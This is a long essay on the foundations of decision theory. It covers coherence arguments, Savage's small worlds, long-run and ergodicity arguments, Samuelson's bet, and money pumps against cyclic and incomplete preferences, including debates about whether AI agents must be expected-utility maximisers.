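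Grace describes three ways such waste could lead to change. The agent might correct itself, its makers might correct it, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. Suppose a creature sometimes treats a red ball as worth ten blue ones and sometimes as worth fifteen. Grace guesses that, after some reform, it will more likely settle on twelve than come to want one exact sequence of red and blue balls. It will then waste less and get more of what it already wanted. Before the reform, it is like two people who want to drive to different towns and keep swapping places at the wheel, so that they don't get as far as either would alone. Grace therefore thinks that becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

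She doesn't claim to know how strong this force is. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. The argument also doesn't clearly apply to something with no preferences, and it doesn't rule out some odd preferences. A creature that always values red balls at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days is consistent, so it has no internal reason to change.

Grace and Shah therefore disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Shah replied that he was disputing the step from being intelligent to having any goals at all. He did not object to the idea that an agent with weak or conflicting goals might come to pursue them more systematically. Grace agreed that the force probably disappears when an agent starts with no goals.

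Ngo's more basic objection is that Grace still hasn't explained what it *means* for a real agent to be a coherent expected-utility maximiser. She wants to define coherence partly by internal preferences, but in a footnote she defines those preferences as a tendency to produce certain outcomes in a range of circumstances. This definition is behavioural, so Shah's construction could undermine it too.

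Ngo compares utility to the "health points" that characters in computer games lose when they are injured. We could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points. Another commenter replied that a theorem showing doctors how to use health points to decide whom to treat first would be extremely useful, even if nobody had defined "damage". Ngo agreed about deciding whom to treat first, but he wouldn't want anybody to design an artificial liver by maximising its health points. A single number leaves out the liver's cells and metabolic pathways, just as it leaves out a mind's concepts, instincts and desires.

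Grace's best reply is an example from her original post. Two couples are sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there, while the other is arguing about whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are doing the same thing, but we expect only the second to drive off once the argument is over. We can identify the conflict independently of what the car does, because we can listen to the people inside. The same is true of a company whose three chief executives keep reversing each other's policies. For a single mind, we would need a similar way to identify the conflicting parts, and Ngo doubts that anyone yet knows enough about how minds work to do this.

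## How does a single choice relate to a series of choices?

Shah's construction treated everything the twitching robot did as one choice of policy. Decision theorists often treat more sensible series of choices in the same way, since the axioms cover only a single choice from a set of lotteries. But nobody can consider every policy open to them. And if a person chooses only once, it isn't obvious why she should judge her options by their average utility.

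### Replacing a series with one policy

In principle, an agent can replace a series of choices with a single choice of policy at the start. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2018) traces this reduction to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who showed in 1944 that it works for every game played over several moves. A policy can include a rule for when to abandon an attack, so a chess player who abandons one halfway through may still be following the policy she chose at the start. The reduction assumes that the agent will carry out the policy it chose.

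Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023), in *Sequential Language-based Decisions*, start from an agent's preferences between plans, which are built from instructions such as "do this, then that" and "if this is true, do that". For example, one plan might be to walk to a café and ring a friend if it is open, and another might be to ring the friend first, then walk to the café and ring back if it is closed. They prove that if the agent's ranking of plans is complete and transitive and satisfies one further axiom, she ranks plans as if she were maximising expected utility.

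The further axiom compares two equally long lists of plans. Suppose that in every starting situation the two lists prescribe the same things, each the same number of times. If she finds every plan on the first list except the last at least as good as the plan in the same position on the second, she must find the last plan on the first list no better than the last on the second. It follows that she is indifferent between two plans that prescribe the same thing in every situation, however they are worded.

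The reduction greatly increases the number of options the agent must choose between. Suppose that at each of n steps an agent chooses between two actions and then observes one of two things. Its policy needs one instruction for the first step, two for the second (one for each thing it may have observed), four for the third, and so on. That makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 instructions. Each instruction can specify either action, so there are 2^(2ⁿ − 1) policies.

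| Steps | Instructions in a policy | Possible policies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

The agent can find the best of these policies by backward induction instead of comparing them one by one. It first finds the best action in every situation it could face at the last step, then uses those results to find the best actions at the step before, and so on back to the start. If the agent cares about its own past actions as well as what it observes, a five-step problem has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 such situations. That is far fewer than the two billion policies, but a thirty-step problem has nearly 4 × 10¹⁷ situations. An agent whose utility is a sum of rewards can save more work by treating all pasts that lead to the same state alike.

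### Savage's small worlds

Leonard Savage contrasted two proverbs, "Look before you leap" and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it", and built his theory on the first. Taken to its limit, looking before leaping would mean considering every possible policy for the rest of one's life, given everything that might happen, and choosing one now. Savage admitted that it is "utterly beyond our power" to plan even a picnic or play a game of chess this way, as his son Sam Savage quotes in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020).

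Savage meant his theory for small worlds. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a world as small if you can always think your choices through in advance, and as large if there are some you can't settle until you face them.

A small world for a picnic might have two acts (going to the beach or to the park) and two states of nature (rain and no rain). But "a dry afternoon at the beach" is a gamble, because the car park may be full. Suppose a woman knows it will stay dry, and she values a dry afternoon at the beach at 10 and one in the park at 9. If there is a 1/5 chance that the beach car park is full, which would make the trip worth 0, the beach is worth only 8. She will wrongly choose the beach unless her 10 already allowed for that chance.

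In Savage's ideal, such details can never change the decision, because the small world's utilities already take them into account. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) rejects this ideal, arguing that people change their minds when they make more considerations explicit.

Savage's axioms don't test whether a person's probabilities are accurate, but Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, explains why Savage still thought consistency worth having. A person can use the axioms to check her gut feelings by asking what she would believe and choose if various things turned out to be true. If her answers conflict, she can revise them until they are consistent. Savage did this himself when he learnt that his answers to Allais's problem were inconsistent.

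She can complete this process before she acts only if the world is small, so in a large world something she had not thought through may give her a good reason to reconsider her beliefs from scratch instead of updating her old probabilities. Binmore compares people who apply the theory everywhere to someone who applies Euclid's geometry to the Earth's whole surface. The angles of a small triangle add up to almost exactly 180 degrees, but those of a large one can add up to much more.

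Binmore counts games as small worlds "almost by definition", whereas Savage thought that we couldn't plan even a game of chess. The rules of chess determine which games are possible, but no player can examine them all. Planning a whole series of choices in advance therefore requires a list of possibilities that is short enough to examine as well as complete.

A respondent in the August 2024 LessWrong thread on money pumps made a similar objection to extending von Neumann and Morgenstern's model to real life. The outcomes would have to describe the agent's whole future, including everything its actions could ever affect, and its options would be all the possible sequences of those actions. But nobody knows how their actions will affect the far future, or even what they will be able to do then. The respondent concluded that the idealisation went too far.

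That is a good objection to using the model as a procedure for running one's life, but a weaker one to using it to compare a few policies that someone has thought of in other ways. We can ask whether a beach picnic with a backup plan is better than one without, even if we can't list everything else the picnickers might do. The answer still depends on what we have left out, as it did with the car park.

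### Choosing before the calculation is finished

People with limited time usually look a few steps ahead, estimate how promising the result is, act, and then look again. A game in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. A player gets 0 if she chooses Safe. If she chooses Risky, her opponent picks from a list of replies. Every reply gives her 1 except the last, which gives her −1. He wants her to lose, so he will pick the last, and she should choose Safe.

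Suppose there are 100 replies and she checks one per second, in order. After a minute she will have checked 60, all of which lead to a win. She could still choose Safe, perhaps out of caution, but her calculation won't have shown that she should. If she had worked out the answer before the game and remembered it, she wouldn't need to calculate.

*Defeasible Decisions* suggests that agents start with a small model and enlarge it as they deliberate. Such an agent may commit to one bet when more thought would have led it to another, and the two bets together might guarantee a loss. According to the paper, this is harmless because an agent that had committed to the first bet would not go on to make the second.

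Ortega and Lee describe bounded agents mathematically. The agent starts with a probability p₀(x) of choosing each option x, which we can think of as its habits, and deliberation changes this to p(x). The bounded agent behaves as if it were maximising

F = Σ p(x)·U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x)·log(p(x)/p₀(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its habits, and β determines how much that lowers F. F is highest when p(x) is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(β·U(x)).

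For the first walker, taking the umbrella had an expected utility of 5 and leaving it had an expected utility of 4. If she is equally likely to do either before she thinks about it, she takes it with probability 0.5 when β is 0, 0.73 when β is 1, and 0.99 when β is 5. As β grows, her behaviour approaches the ideal maximiser's. In this model, she tries to maximise expected utility until she runs out of time. She doesn't consider how much effort thinking takes, since that would itself take thought.

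### Why should an average govern a choice made once?

A traditional defence of averaging is that it pays in the long run. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a ticket that costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads, for an expected profit of 10p. Someone who buys ten tickets, each for a new toss, has a 0.377 chance of not making a profit. With 100 tickets the chance falls to 0.028, and with 1,000 it is less than one in a million. By the law of large numbers, the average profit per ticket is very likely to approach 10p as the number of tickets grows.

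The long-run argument doesn't require people to face the same choice repeatedly, which they rarely do. The post *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* considers a strategy for a series of different choices. The expected total utility is the sum of the expected utilities of the individual choices. If the uncertainties are independent, the variances also add up. After enough choices, the actual total is therefore likely to be fairly close to the expected total, as long as no single choice matters vastly more than the rest and earlier choices don't affect which choices come later.

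A commenter pointed out that the average converges but the total does not. Someone who gains or loses 1 on each of n fair tosses will typically end up about √n away from 0, which is 10 after 100 tosses and 100 after 10,000. The post's author replied that our lives are finite, so perfect convergence doesn't matter much. The argument also adds up the utilities of separate choices, which is a substantial assumption about preferences, and one that the postwoman who wanted both letters delivered violates.

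Even with these repairs, the argument doesn't cover a one-off choice. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian's *Expected Utility Maximization*, an adaptation of two essays by Joe Carlsmith, describes a donor choosing between two charities. Charity A will save one patient for certain. Charity B will give 1,000 people an old drug that has a 1% chance of working against a new strain of their disease. The drug will work for all of them or for none. If the donor values every life equally, B has ten times the expected utility of A, but it will probably save nobody.

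Repetition wouldn't necessarily help. If the drug doesn't work, the donor could fund it a hundred times and never save anyone. Imagining many like-minded people each choosing once isn't enough either. If there is a 5% chance that an asteroid is heading for Earth and they all work on deflecting it, there is a 95% chance that all their work is irrelevant. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian therefore offer three arguments for choosing B that don't rely on repetition.

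Their first argument breaks a long shot into a series of coin tosses. Suppose the donor prefers an even chance of saving five people to saving one for certain, and an even chance of saving fifteen to saving five for certain. If the first coin lands heads, she will give up saving five for certain to take the second toss. Together, these choices give her a 1/4 chance of saving fifteen people, so she should prefer that chance to saving one for certain.

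We can extend this to chances as low as 1%. Suppose she is always indifferent between saving some number of people for certain and an even chance of saving twice as many. After seven such gambles in a row, she is indifferent between saving one person for certain and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. Charity B offers a higher chance than 0.8% of saving many more than 128 people.

This follows from the independence axiom, which requires her preference between five certain lives and the second toss to stay the same when both depend on the first. The argument also applies to chances far below 1%. After thirty tosses, she would have to be indifferent between saving one person and a chance of less than one in a billion of saving more than a billion. If she finds this absurd, she can keep the axiom and decide that, at some point, twice as many lives are less than twice as valuable.

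The second argument uses an urn of 100 balls, from which one is drawn. Charity B is like saving all 1,000 people if ball 1 is drawn and nobody otherwise. Balls 1 and 2 are equally likely, so it makes no difference to Bob, one of the 1,000, which of them saves him. We can therefore move Bob to ball 2, then Sally to ball 3, and so on until each ball saves ten people. Ten people are then saved for certain, which is clearly better than saving one.

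However, a cautious donor might think that moving Bob is an improvement, because somebody would then survive if ball 2 came up. She could then prefer ten certain lives to charity A, and charity A to charity B. The argument works only if the value of saving Bob doesn't depend on how many other people are saved with him.

The third argument is based on what the 1,000 people would want. If charity A would choose its one patient at random, each of them has a 0.1% chance of survival under A and a 1% chance under B, so everyone would prefer B. This is the most persuasive of the three arguments for a donor who wants to help them, since choosing A would make each of them ten times less likely to live. It doesn't apply directly if she already knows whom A would save, though Carlsmith and Balasubramanian argue that this shouldn't matter morally. It also doesn't help somebody gambling with their own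 money.

### A bet that grows on average

Repetition sometimes makes choosing by expected return look worse. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a startup that has a 20% chance of returning ten times an investment and otherwise returns nothing. The expected return is twice the stake. But someone who puts all her money into ten such startups in a row goes bankrupt unless all ten succeed, which has about a one in ten million chance of happening.

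Suppose instead that she receives £100,000 every year, invests it in a new startup and never reinvests the profits. A single success in ten years matches the £1,000,000 she would have had by saving, and she has an 89% chance of at least one. The bets are the same, but in the first case an early loss leaves her nothing to invest later.

A less extreme bet multiplies a person's wealth by 1.5 if a fair coin lands heads and by 0.6 if it lands tails. The mean grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the median shrinks by about 5% a round. After two rounds, £100 has become £225, £90, £90 or £36, with equal probability. The mean is £110.25, but the player has lost money in three of the four cases.

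| Rounds | Mean, as a multiple of the stake | Median, as a multiple of the stake | Chance of being ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.63 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 100 | 131 | 0.005 | 14% |

More than half of the final mean comes from runs with at least 71 heads in 100 tosses, which happen about once in 62,000 attempts.

The physicist Ole Peters concludes from cases like this that expected value is the wrong guide, because it averages over many people playing side by side, whereas a single person plays the rounds one after another. Roughly, a quantity is ergodic if its average across many people equals its average over time for one person, and wealth in this bet is not ergodic. Peters recommends using the growth rate of one person's wealth over time, which here is ½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6, or about −0.053 a round, so one should refuse the bet.

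Economists have replied that expected utility theory doesn't tell people to maximise expected money, because utility need not be linear in money. If a person's utility is the logarithm of her wealth, as Bernoulli proposed, each round lowers her expected utility by the same amount, 0.053, so she refuses even a single round.

Peters attributes the logarithm to the way gains and losses multiply in the bet, whereas an expected-utility theorist attributes it to how much the person values money. The two approaches can therefore disagree about other bets. Suppose someone with £100 can repeatedly toss a coin to win £50 or lose £40, and these amounts don't change with her wealth. Leaving aside the danger of running out of money, Peters's approach favours this bet, because her wealth grows by £5 a round on average. A person with logarithmic utility refuses the first toss, because 150 × 60 is less than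 100².

Peters is right that we can't evaluate a bet without knowing how it affects later ones, but a choice between policies for the whole series already takes those effects into account. Among policies that stake a fixed fraction of wealth on each round of the multiplicative bet, the logarithmic player prefers to stake a quarter. Heads then multiplies her wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so her median wealth grows by about 0.6% a round.

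Someone whose utility is linear in her final wealth should stake everything in all 100 rounds, despite an 86% chance of ending up poorer. Most people would be foolish to do this, because they don't value money that way. But linear utility makes more sense for a group. If 1,000 people each tossed their own coin and shared their wealth equally after every round, their wealth would almost certainly grow by about 5% a round.

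### Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson discussed a colleague who turned down a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100, but said he would accept 100 such tosses. Samuelson argued that this was a mistake. Suppose the colleague maximises expected utility and would refuse a single toss at any level of wealth he might reach during the series. Whatever happens in the first 99 tosses, he would refuse the hundredth, so he should prefer 99 tosses to 100. For the same reason he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

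On this view, the colleague has misunderstood the law of large numbers. A hundred tosses make his average gain more predictable but his total gain less so. The standard deviation of the total rises from $150 for one toss to $1,500 for 100, and the most he can lose rises from $100 to $10,000.

Still, he would win $5,000 on average, and his chance of losing anything is only about 1 in 2,300. Samuelson's proof is valid, but it relies on the strong assumption that the colleague would refuse the toss however rich or poor he became along the way. One utility function with this property is −e^(−x/200), where x is his total gain in dollars. One toss lowers his expected utility from −1 to about −1.008, and 100 tosses lower it to about −2.29. But someone with this utility function would also refuse an even chance of losing $139 or winning any sum at all. If the colleague isn't that cautious, he may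 refuse a toss at his present wealth but accept one when he is richer, in which case the proof doesn't apply.

He could also reject averaging. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility, which starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of its probability rather than the probability itself. Suppose the colleague values money linearly but squares the probabilities. One toss is then worth −100 + (1/2)² × 300 = −$25, so he refuses it, but a hundred tosses are worth about $4,150, so he accepts them. Samuelson's first step fails because adding a hundredth toss to the other 99 raises their value by about $46, even though a single toss on its own has negative value.

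This fits what the colleague said, but it makes small worlds harder to use. An expected-utility maximiser can replace a gamble inside a larger decision with its expected utility and get the same answer. The colleague can't do this, because the value of one toss depends on the other risks he is taking. Before refusing a single toss, he would have to consider all the other gambles in his life, because the toss might be worth accepting alongside them. Rachael Briggs objects on these grounds that people who follow Buchak's rule lose a valuable way of simplifying their decisions, and argues that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. Buchak maintains that the objection fails.

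## What do money-pump arguments establish?

Money-pump arguments are another way to defend Briggs's view that only expected-utility maximisers are rational. They try to show that anyone who violates an axiom has irrational preferences, because some possible series of offers would lead her to pay for something she could have kept for free. It doesn't matter how likely she is to get such offers. Gustafsson thinks that whether somebody is rational can't depend on whom she happens to trade with.

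### The dean and the three contracts

*Money-Pump Arguments* begins with an example from 1955. A professor has a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 a year (A). The dean also has contracts for an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The professor goes by prestige when the salaries are close, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But $1,000 is too much to give up for prestige, so she prefers C to A.

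The dean charges her $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and a third $20 to swap B for A. She accepts each swap because she prefers the new contract by more than $20. She ends up with her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the cycle.

The argument assumes that the agent would accept some loss to get what she prefers. Gustafsson writes A⁻ for an outcome just like A but slightly worse in some respect the agent cares about. He assumes that if she prefers A to B, then for some small enough loss she still prefers A⁻ to B, so that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. The loss need not be money, and giving money away isn't irrational for someone who doesn't care about it.

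Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump covers only cycles, and transitivity can fail in other ways. Suppose the professor prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between C and A. She may then refuse to pay for the first swap. Gustafsson's solution is to replace the contracts with lotteries. Suppose the colour of a ball determines which contract she gets:

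| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

G₁ gives her a better contract than G₂ if the ball is red or green, and an equally good one if it is blue, so she should prefer G₁ to G₂. For the same reason, she should prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. Her preferences between the lotteries form a cycle, so the dean can pump her after all.

### Paying to fly to Paris and paying to fly home

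Grace's traveller also pays to end up where she started, say £100 for each of two flights. If outcomes are trajectories, she chose "some days in Paris, then home with £200 less" over "at home throughout". That is a single preference, so it can't form a cycle. She lost £200, but she preferred making the trip to keeping the money.

Similarly, a commenter on *A confusion about preference orderings* points out that an agent that likes going round a cycle of states is rational by orthodox standards even if it pays for every lap.

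To money-pump someone, an exploiter has to sell her an outcome she already had. The dean's third swap gives the professor contract A again. But if outcomes are complete trajectories, "A after three swaps" is a different outcome from "A from the start", and she may have different preferences about each.

The argument works again if we assume that she cares only about what she has at the end, including her money. She is then indifferent between any two trajectories τ and τ′ that end with the same contract and the same bank balance (τ ∼ τ′). nostalgebraist makes this assumption explicit in *A confusion about preference orderings*, where the states capture everything the agent cares about and she has no further preferences about the route she takes through them. "A with $60 less" is then worse than "A", whatever happened in between. So the pump shows that cyclic preferences can leave an agent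 worse off if she cares only about end states, but it doesn't show that she should care only about them.

Gustafsson needs a weaker assumption. He allows outcomes to include anything, but treats two outcomes as the same if a rational person must be indifferent between them. This is close to Broome's rule about redescription. The traveller has a defence, because it is reasonable to want to see Paris. The professor might say that she dislikes "A⁻ when I could have kept A" more than A⁻ itself, but Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about that difference.

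He also uses the rule to test the preferences of Maurice, who would stay at home rather than go to Rome but thinks it cowardly to choose home over mountaineering. Cowardice is what Maurice can reasonably care about, so "home, when the alternative was Rome" becomes "home, without being a coward". Gustafsson thinks Maurice could face a choice between that outcome and mountaineering. If he would still choose mountaineering, his preferences really are cyclic.

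### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers

The professor treated each swap as if it were the only choice she would ever make. Decision theorists call this myopic choice, and they usually distinguish three ways of looking further ahead. The case of Ulysses illustrates them. He wants to hear the Sirens and get home, but he knows that their song will make him want to steer towards them.

- A naive chooser picks a plan whose result she likes now, without asking whether she will stick to it. A naive Ulysses sets off intending to sail past, and is shipwrecked.
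- A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want at each later point, and picks the best option given those predictions. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast.
- A resolute chooser adopts a plan and carries it out, even if she would now choose differently had she not adopted it. A resolute Ulysses sails past without any ropes.

The dean might succeed only because the professor doesn't know what he will offer next. A swindler who knows more than his victim can exploit perfectly rational people, so a fair test has to let her know all the offers in advance. Suppose the dean announces them, and charges only for the last swap. A sophisticated professor works backwards:

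1. At the last offer, she would have B and could get A⁻. She would accept, because she prefers A⁻ to B.
2. At the second offer, accepting B would therefore lead to A⁻. She would refuse and keep C, because she prefers C to A⁻.
3. At the first offer, accepting C would therefore leave her with C. She accepts, because she prefers C to A.

She ends up with C and has paid nothing, so this pump doesn't work on her.

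In the first step, she compared only A⁻ and B. She ignored that she could have kept A, because she could no longer get it for free. This reasoning relies on decision-tree separability, the assumption that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from it.

Dalcy objects to money pumps because they rely on this assumption. Someone with cyclic preferences about pizza toppings could look at the whole series of offers, pick an ending in which she hasn't been money-pumped, and refuse any swap that leads elsewhere. Dalcy describes agents that can't do this as having no memory.

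That claim is a little too strong, because under separability an agent can still remember everything that has happened and learn from it. She can also keep a promise because breaking it would make the outcome worse. But she can't reject A⁻ merely because she once had the chance to keep A.

One respondent in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* thought that introducing memory avoided the real question of whether to model the agent as having a preference ordering at all. Another reply was that money-pump arguments don't settle this question either, because they assume that the answer is yes.

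### A pump that works on people who look ahead

In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz described a money pump for sophisticated choosers, in which the exploiter repeats any offer the agent refuses, up to three offers in all. Working backwards, the professor would accept all three swaps and end up with A⁻. But her reasoning relies on predictions about what she would do after making an irrational choice. If she had chosen irrationally once, she might have little reason to expect her next choice to be rational.

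*A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) avoids this problem by making the exploiter ask for money first. In the dean's office, the professor has contract A, and the dean first offers to end the meeting if she pays him $20. If she refuses, he will offer to swap A for B at no charge. If she refuses that too, he will offer to swap A for C at no charge. Accepting any offer ends the meeting.

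At the third offer she would take C, because she prefers it to A. So at the second offer she would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer, she is therefore choosing between paying $20 to keep A (A⁻) and ending up with B. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she pays $20 for a contract she already had.

This argument doesn't require her to trust herself after an irrational choice. Suppose she could rationally refuse both of the first two offers. She would then be rational at the third offer and take C, which means refusing B was irrational. So if she can rationally refuse the first offer, she must take B at the second. But then refusing the first offer was irrational too, because she prefers A⁻ to B.

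If a one-cent difference in price doesn't change her preferences, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can extend the series until she pays more than a million dollars. The dean first asks for $1,000,000.02 to let her keep A. If she refuses, he offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on down to a final choice between C for one cent and A for nothing. She prefers each offer to the next, even though it costs a cent more. She therefore accepts the first, and the dean never makes the other hundred million offers.

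Looking ahead has made her worse off, since a myopic professor would refuse the first two offers and get C for free.

| | Dean swaps in a circle, charging for the last swap | Dean asks for money first |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | pays to keep A | gets C for free |
| Naive | may pay to keep A | gets B or C for free |
| Sophisticated | gets C for free | pays to keep A |
| Resolute, with a plan to keep A | keeps A for free | keeps A for free |

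A critic might say that the sophisticated professor makes no mistake when she pays, since paying is the best she can do given how she will choose later. Gustafsson agrees, but argues that her preferences are at fault. Because they form a cycle, she can't rely on herself to keep A.

Arif Ahmed proposed a way to avoid this pump without full resoluteness. The professor could refuse to take any step that might lead to a result she would reject if she were choosing among all the possible results at once. She would reject A⁻ in that choice because A is also available, so she refuses to pay.

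Gustafsson answers with a pump based on a lottery. The professor has an equal chance of getting contract A, B or C. Whichever she gets, the dean will offer to swap it for the one she prefers to it for two small fees, and she will accept. Each contract would still be equally likely after the swap, but she would have paid two fees. Before the draw, the dean offers not to propose a swap if she pays one fee. Neither path leads to a result that she would choose from the full list, so Ahmed's rule doesn't exclude either, and she pays one fee to avoid paying two.

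### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

A resolute professor plans to keep A and so escapes every pump in the table. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how she could do this and rejects all of them as replies to money-pump arguments.

The simplest account is that she follows the plan even though she prefers not to. At the third offer of the pay-first pump, she could have C, which she prefers to A, but she keeps A because that was the plan. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because if her preferences already take into account everything she cares about, she has no other reason to follow the plan. The plan saved her from paying $20, but by the third offer nobody is asking her for $20, and giving up C does nothing for her.

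On two other accounts, adopting the plan changes her so that she either no longer wants C or can no longer take it. Gustafsson replies to the first that if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid the pump, the argument against those preferences has succeeded. As for the second, people can usually still break their plans. Binding herself to the plan would be an additional option, which the original series of offers doesn't include. If we include it, the exploiter can make it expensive enough that she won't choose it.

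She might instead care about sticking to her plans. Some defenders of resolute choice describe this as a second-order preference, but Gustafsson thinks it belongs among her ordinary preferences, since those are supposed to cover everything she cares about. The outcomes at the third offer are then "A, having stuck to the plan" and "C, having broken it", and she may prefer the first. She could also care about never being pumped, and refuse to pay because of that.

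Gustafsson says it is irrational to care about these things for their own sake. Her past decision gives her no reason to keep A now that the reasons for that decision are gone, and the lost opportunity to keep A for free is a sunk cost. He acknowledges that this goes beyond a purely formal theory, because it restricts what people may rationally want.

That is a big concession. The man who promised to collect his sister can care about keeping his promise, and it isn't obvious why a person can't care in the same way about keeping to a plan she made for herself. Gustafsson may be right that most people don't value consistency with a plan to keep an employment contract. But if somebody does, calling her irrational requires a view about what is worth caring about, and a Humean will reject such a view.

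Quinn thinks that his self-torturer should stop at the setting he planned, although he would prefer to go one further. Gustafsson doesn't accept this as a counterexample, on the grounds that the man's preferences are cyclic and the money-pump argument shows that they are irrational. But that argument assumes separability, which is incompatible with Quinn's solution. So anyone who thinks that the self-torturer's preferences are reasonable and that he should stick to his plan has a reason to reject the argument.

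### Can an exploiter pump incomplete preferences?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley's post *There are no coherence theorems* challenges the claim, common in writing about AI, that theorems show agents will pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent them as maximising expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none.

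Thornley examines the theorems people cite and finds that none of them proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem are about which preferences a utility function can represent, not about exploitation. The complete class theorem shows that a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities that give every possible circumstance a positive chance. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

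An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, so its preferences may be incomplete. Thornley distinguishes the two cases by slightly improving one option. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. In that case, she has a preferential gap between the egg and the album.

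The pump he discusses uses such a gap. Let A be the egg, A⁻ the egg with a dollar less, and B the album. She prefers A to A⁻ but has no preference between B and either of them. An exploiter lets her swap A for B, and then B for A⁻. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and lose a dollar, but her preferences don't force her to accept.

Thornley suggests that she adopt a policy of never choosing an option she strictly disprefers to one she has already turned down. So after giving up A for B, she will not take A⁻.

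He also argues that this policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose she turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy could conflict with her preferences only if it ruled out B as worse than A, while she preferred B to C. But by transitivity C would then be worse than A too. She would have foreseen that turning down A could only get her something worse, so she would have kept A.

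In a comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky offered to supply the missing theorem. He would establish transitivity by charging an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each swap. He would establish completeness by swapping incomparable goods in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, since an agent with no preference between them should not object. He would use the complete class theorem for the rest of the proof.

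Thornley replied that charging for swaps rules out cycles but not every failure of transitivity, and that an agent with his policy would object to the swap that completed the pump. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of an agent that was incoherent but not dominated. He compared Thornley's argument to pointing out that nobody can exploit a rock because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete.

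Another commenter gave an example with fruit. An agent prefers one basket to another if the first has at least as many apples and at least as many bananas, and more of at least one. Otherwise it has no preference. Suppose the agent swaps three apples and one banana for one apple and three bananas, and is then offered two apples and one banana. It has no preference between the new basket and its current one, but the new basket is worse than its original one, so under Thornley's policy it refuses. The exploiter gains nothing, even though the agent has many preferences and there are many pairs of baskets it can't compare.

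*Money-Pump Arguments* contains a stronger pump. Write A⁻⁻ for A with two small losses, and suppose that the agent can't compare any version of A with any version of B. She starts with A, and at each step she can accept the offer and stop, or refuse and go on:

| Step | Offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ |
| 3 | B |
| 4 | B⁻, or keep A |

At the last step she might choose either A or B⁻. Gustafsson argues that she should therefore take B at step 3, because refusing it could leave her with B⁻, which is worse, and couldn't get her anything she prefers to B. At step 2 she might then accept A⁻⁻ or go on to get B. At step 1 she should take A⁻, because refusing it could leave her with A⁻⁻ and couldn't get her anything she prefers to A⁻. So she pays for A although she could have kept it without paying.

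Thornley's policy blocks this pump too. An agent who has refused B will not take B⁻, and one who has refused A⁻ will not take A⁻⁻, so she can safely refuse every offer and keep A. Gustafsson considers the similar policy of following a plan unless one prefers not to. He replies that it gives her no reason to avoid B⁻ at the last step, because B is no longer available and she doesn't prefer A to B⁻.

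So the argument about completeness also depends on separability, but rejecting separability requires less of the agent here. A professor with cyclic preferences must at some point turn down something she prefers in order to keep A. An agent with gaps in her preferences only has to choose between two options she can't rank, and it seems harmless to let her past choices decide. This policy depends on foresight, since an agent who didn't know which options were coming might find that everything left was worse than something she had turned down, though Thornley would blame that on her ignorance.

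He adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms rely on completeness. This is true of the arguments for the full versions of transitivity, independence and continuity. But the pumps against cycles don't rely on completeness, and neither does the one against the Allais choices described below.

Some critics think that gaps in an agent's preferences put it at a disadvantage when it has many opportunities to trade. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* argued that adding trade over time brings agents with incomplete preferences closer to the standard model. John Wentworth and David Lorell developed an argument of this kind in 2023, treating such an agent as a committee whose members each have a veto.

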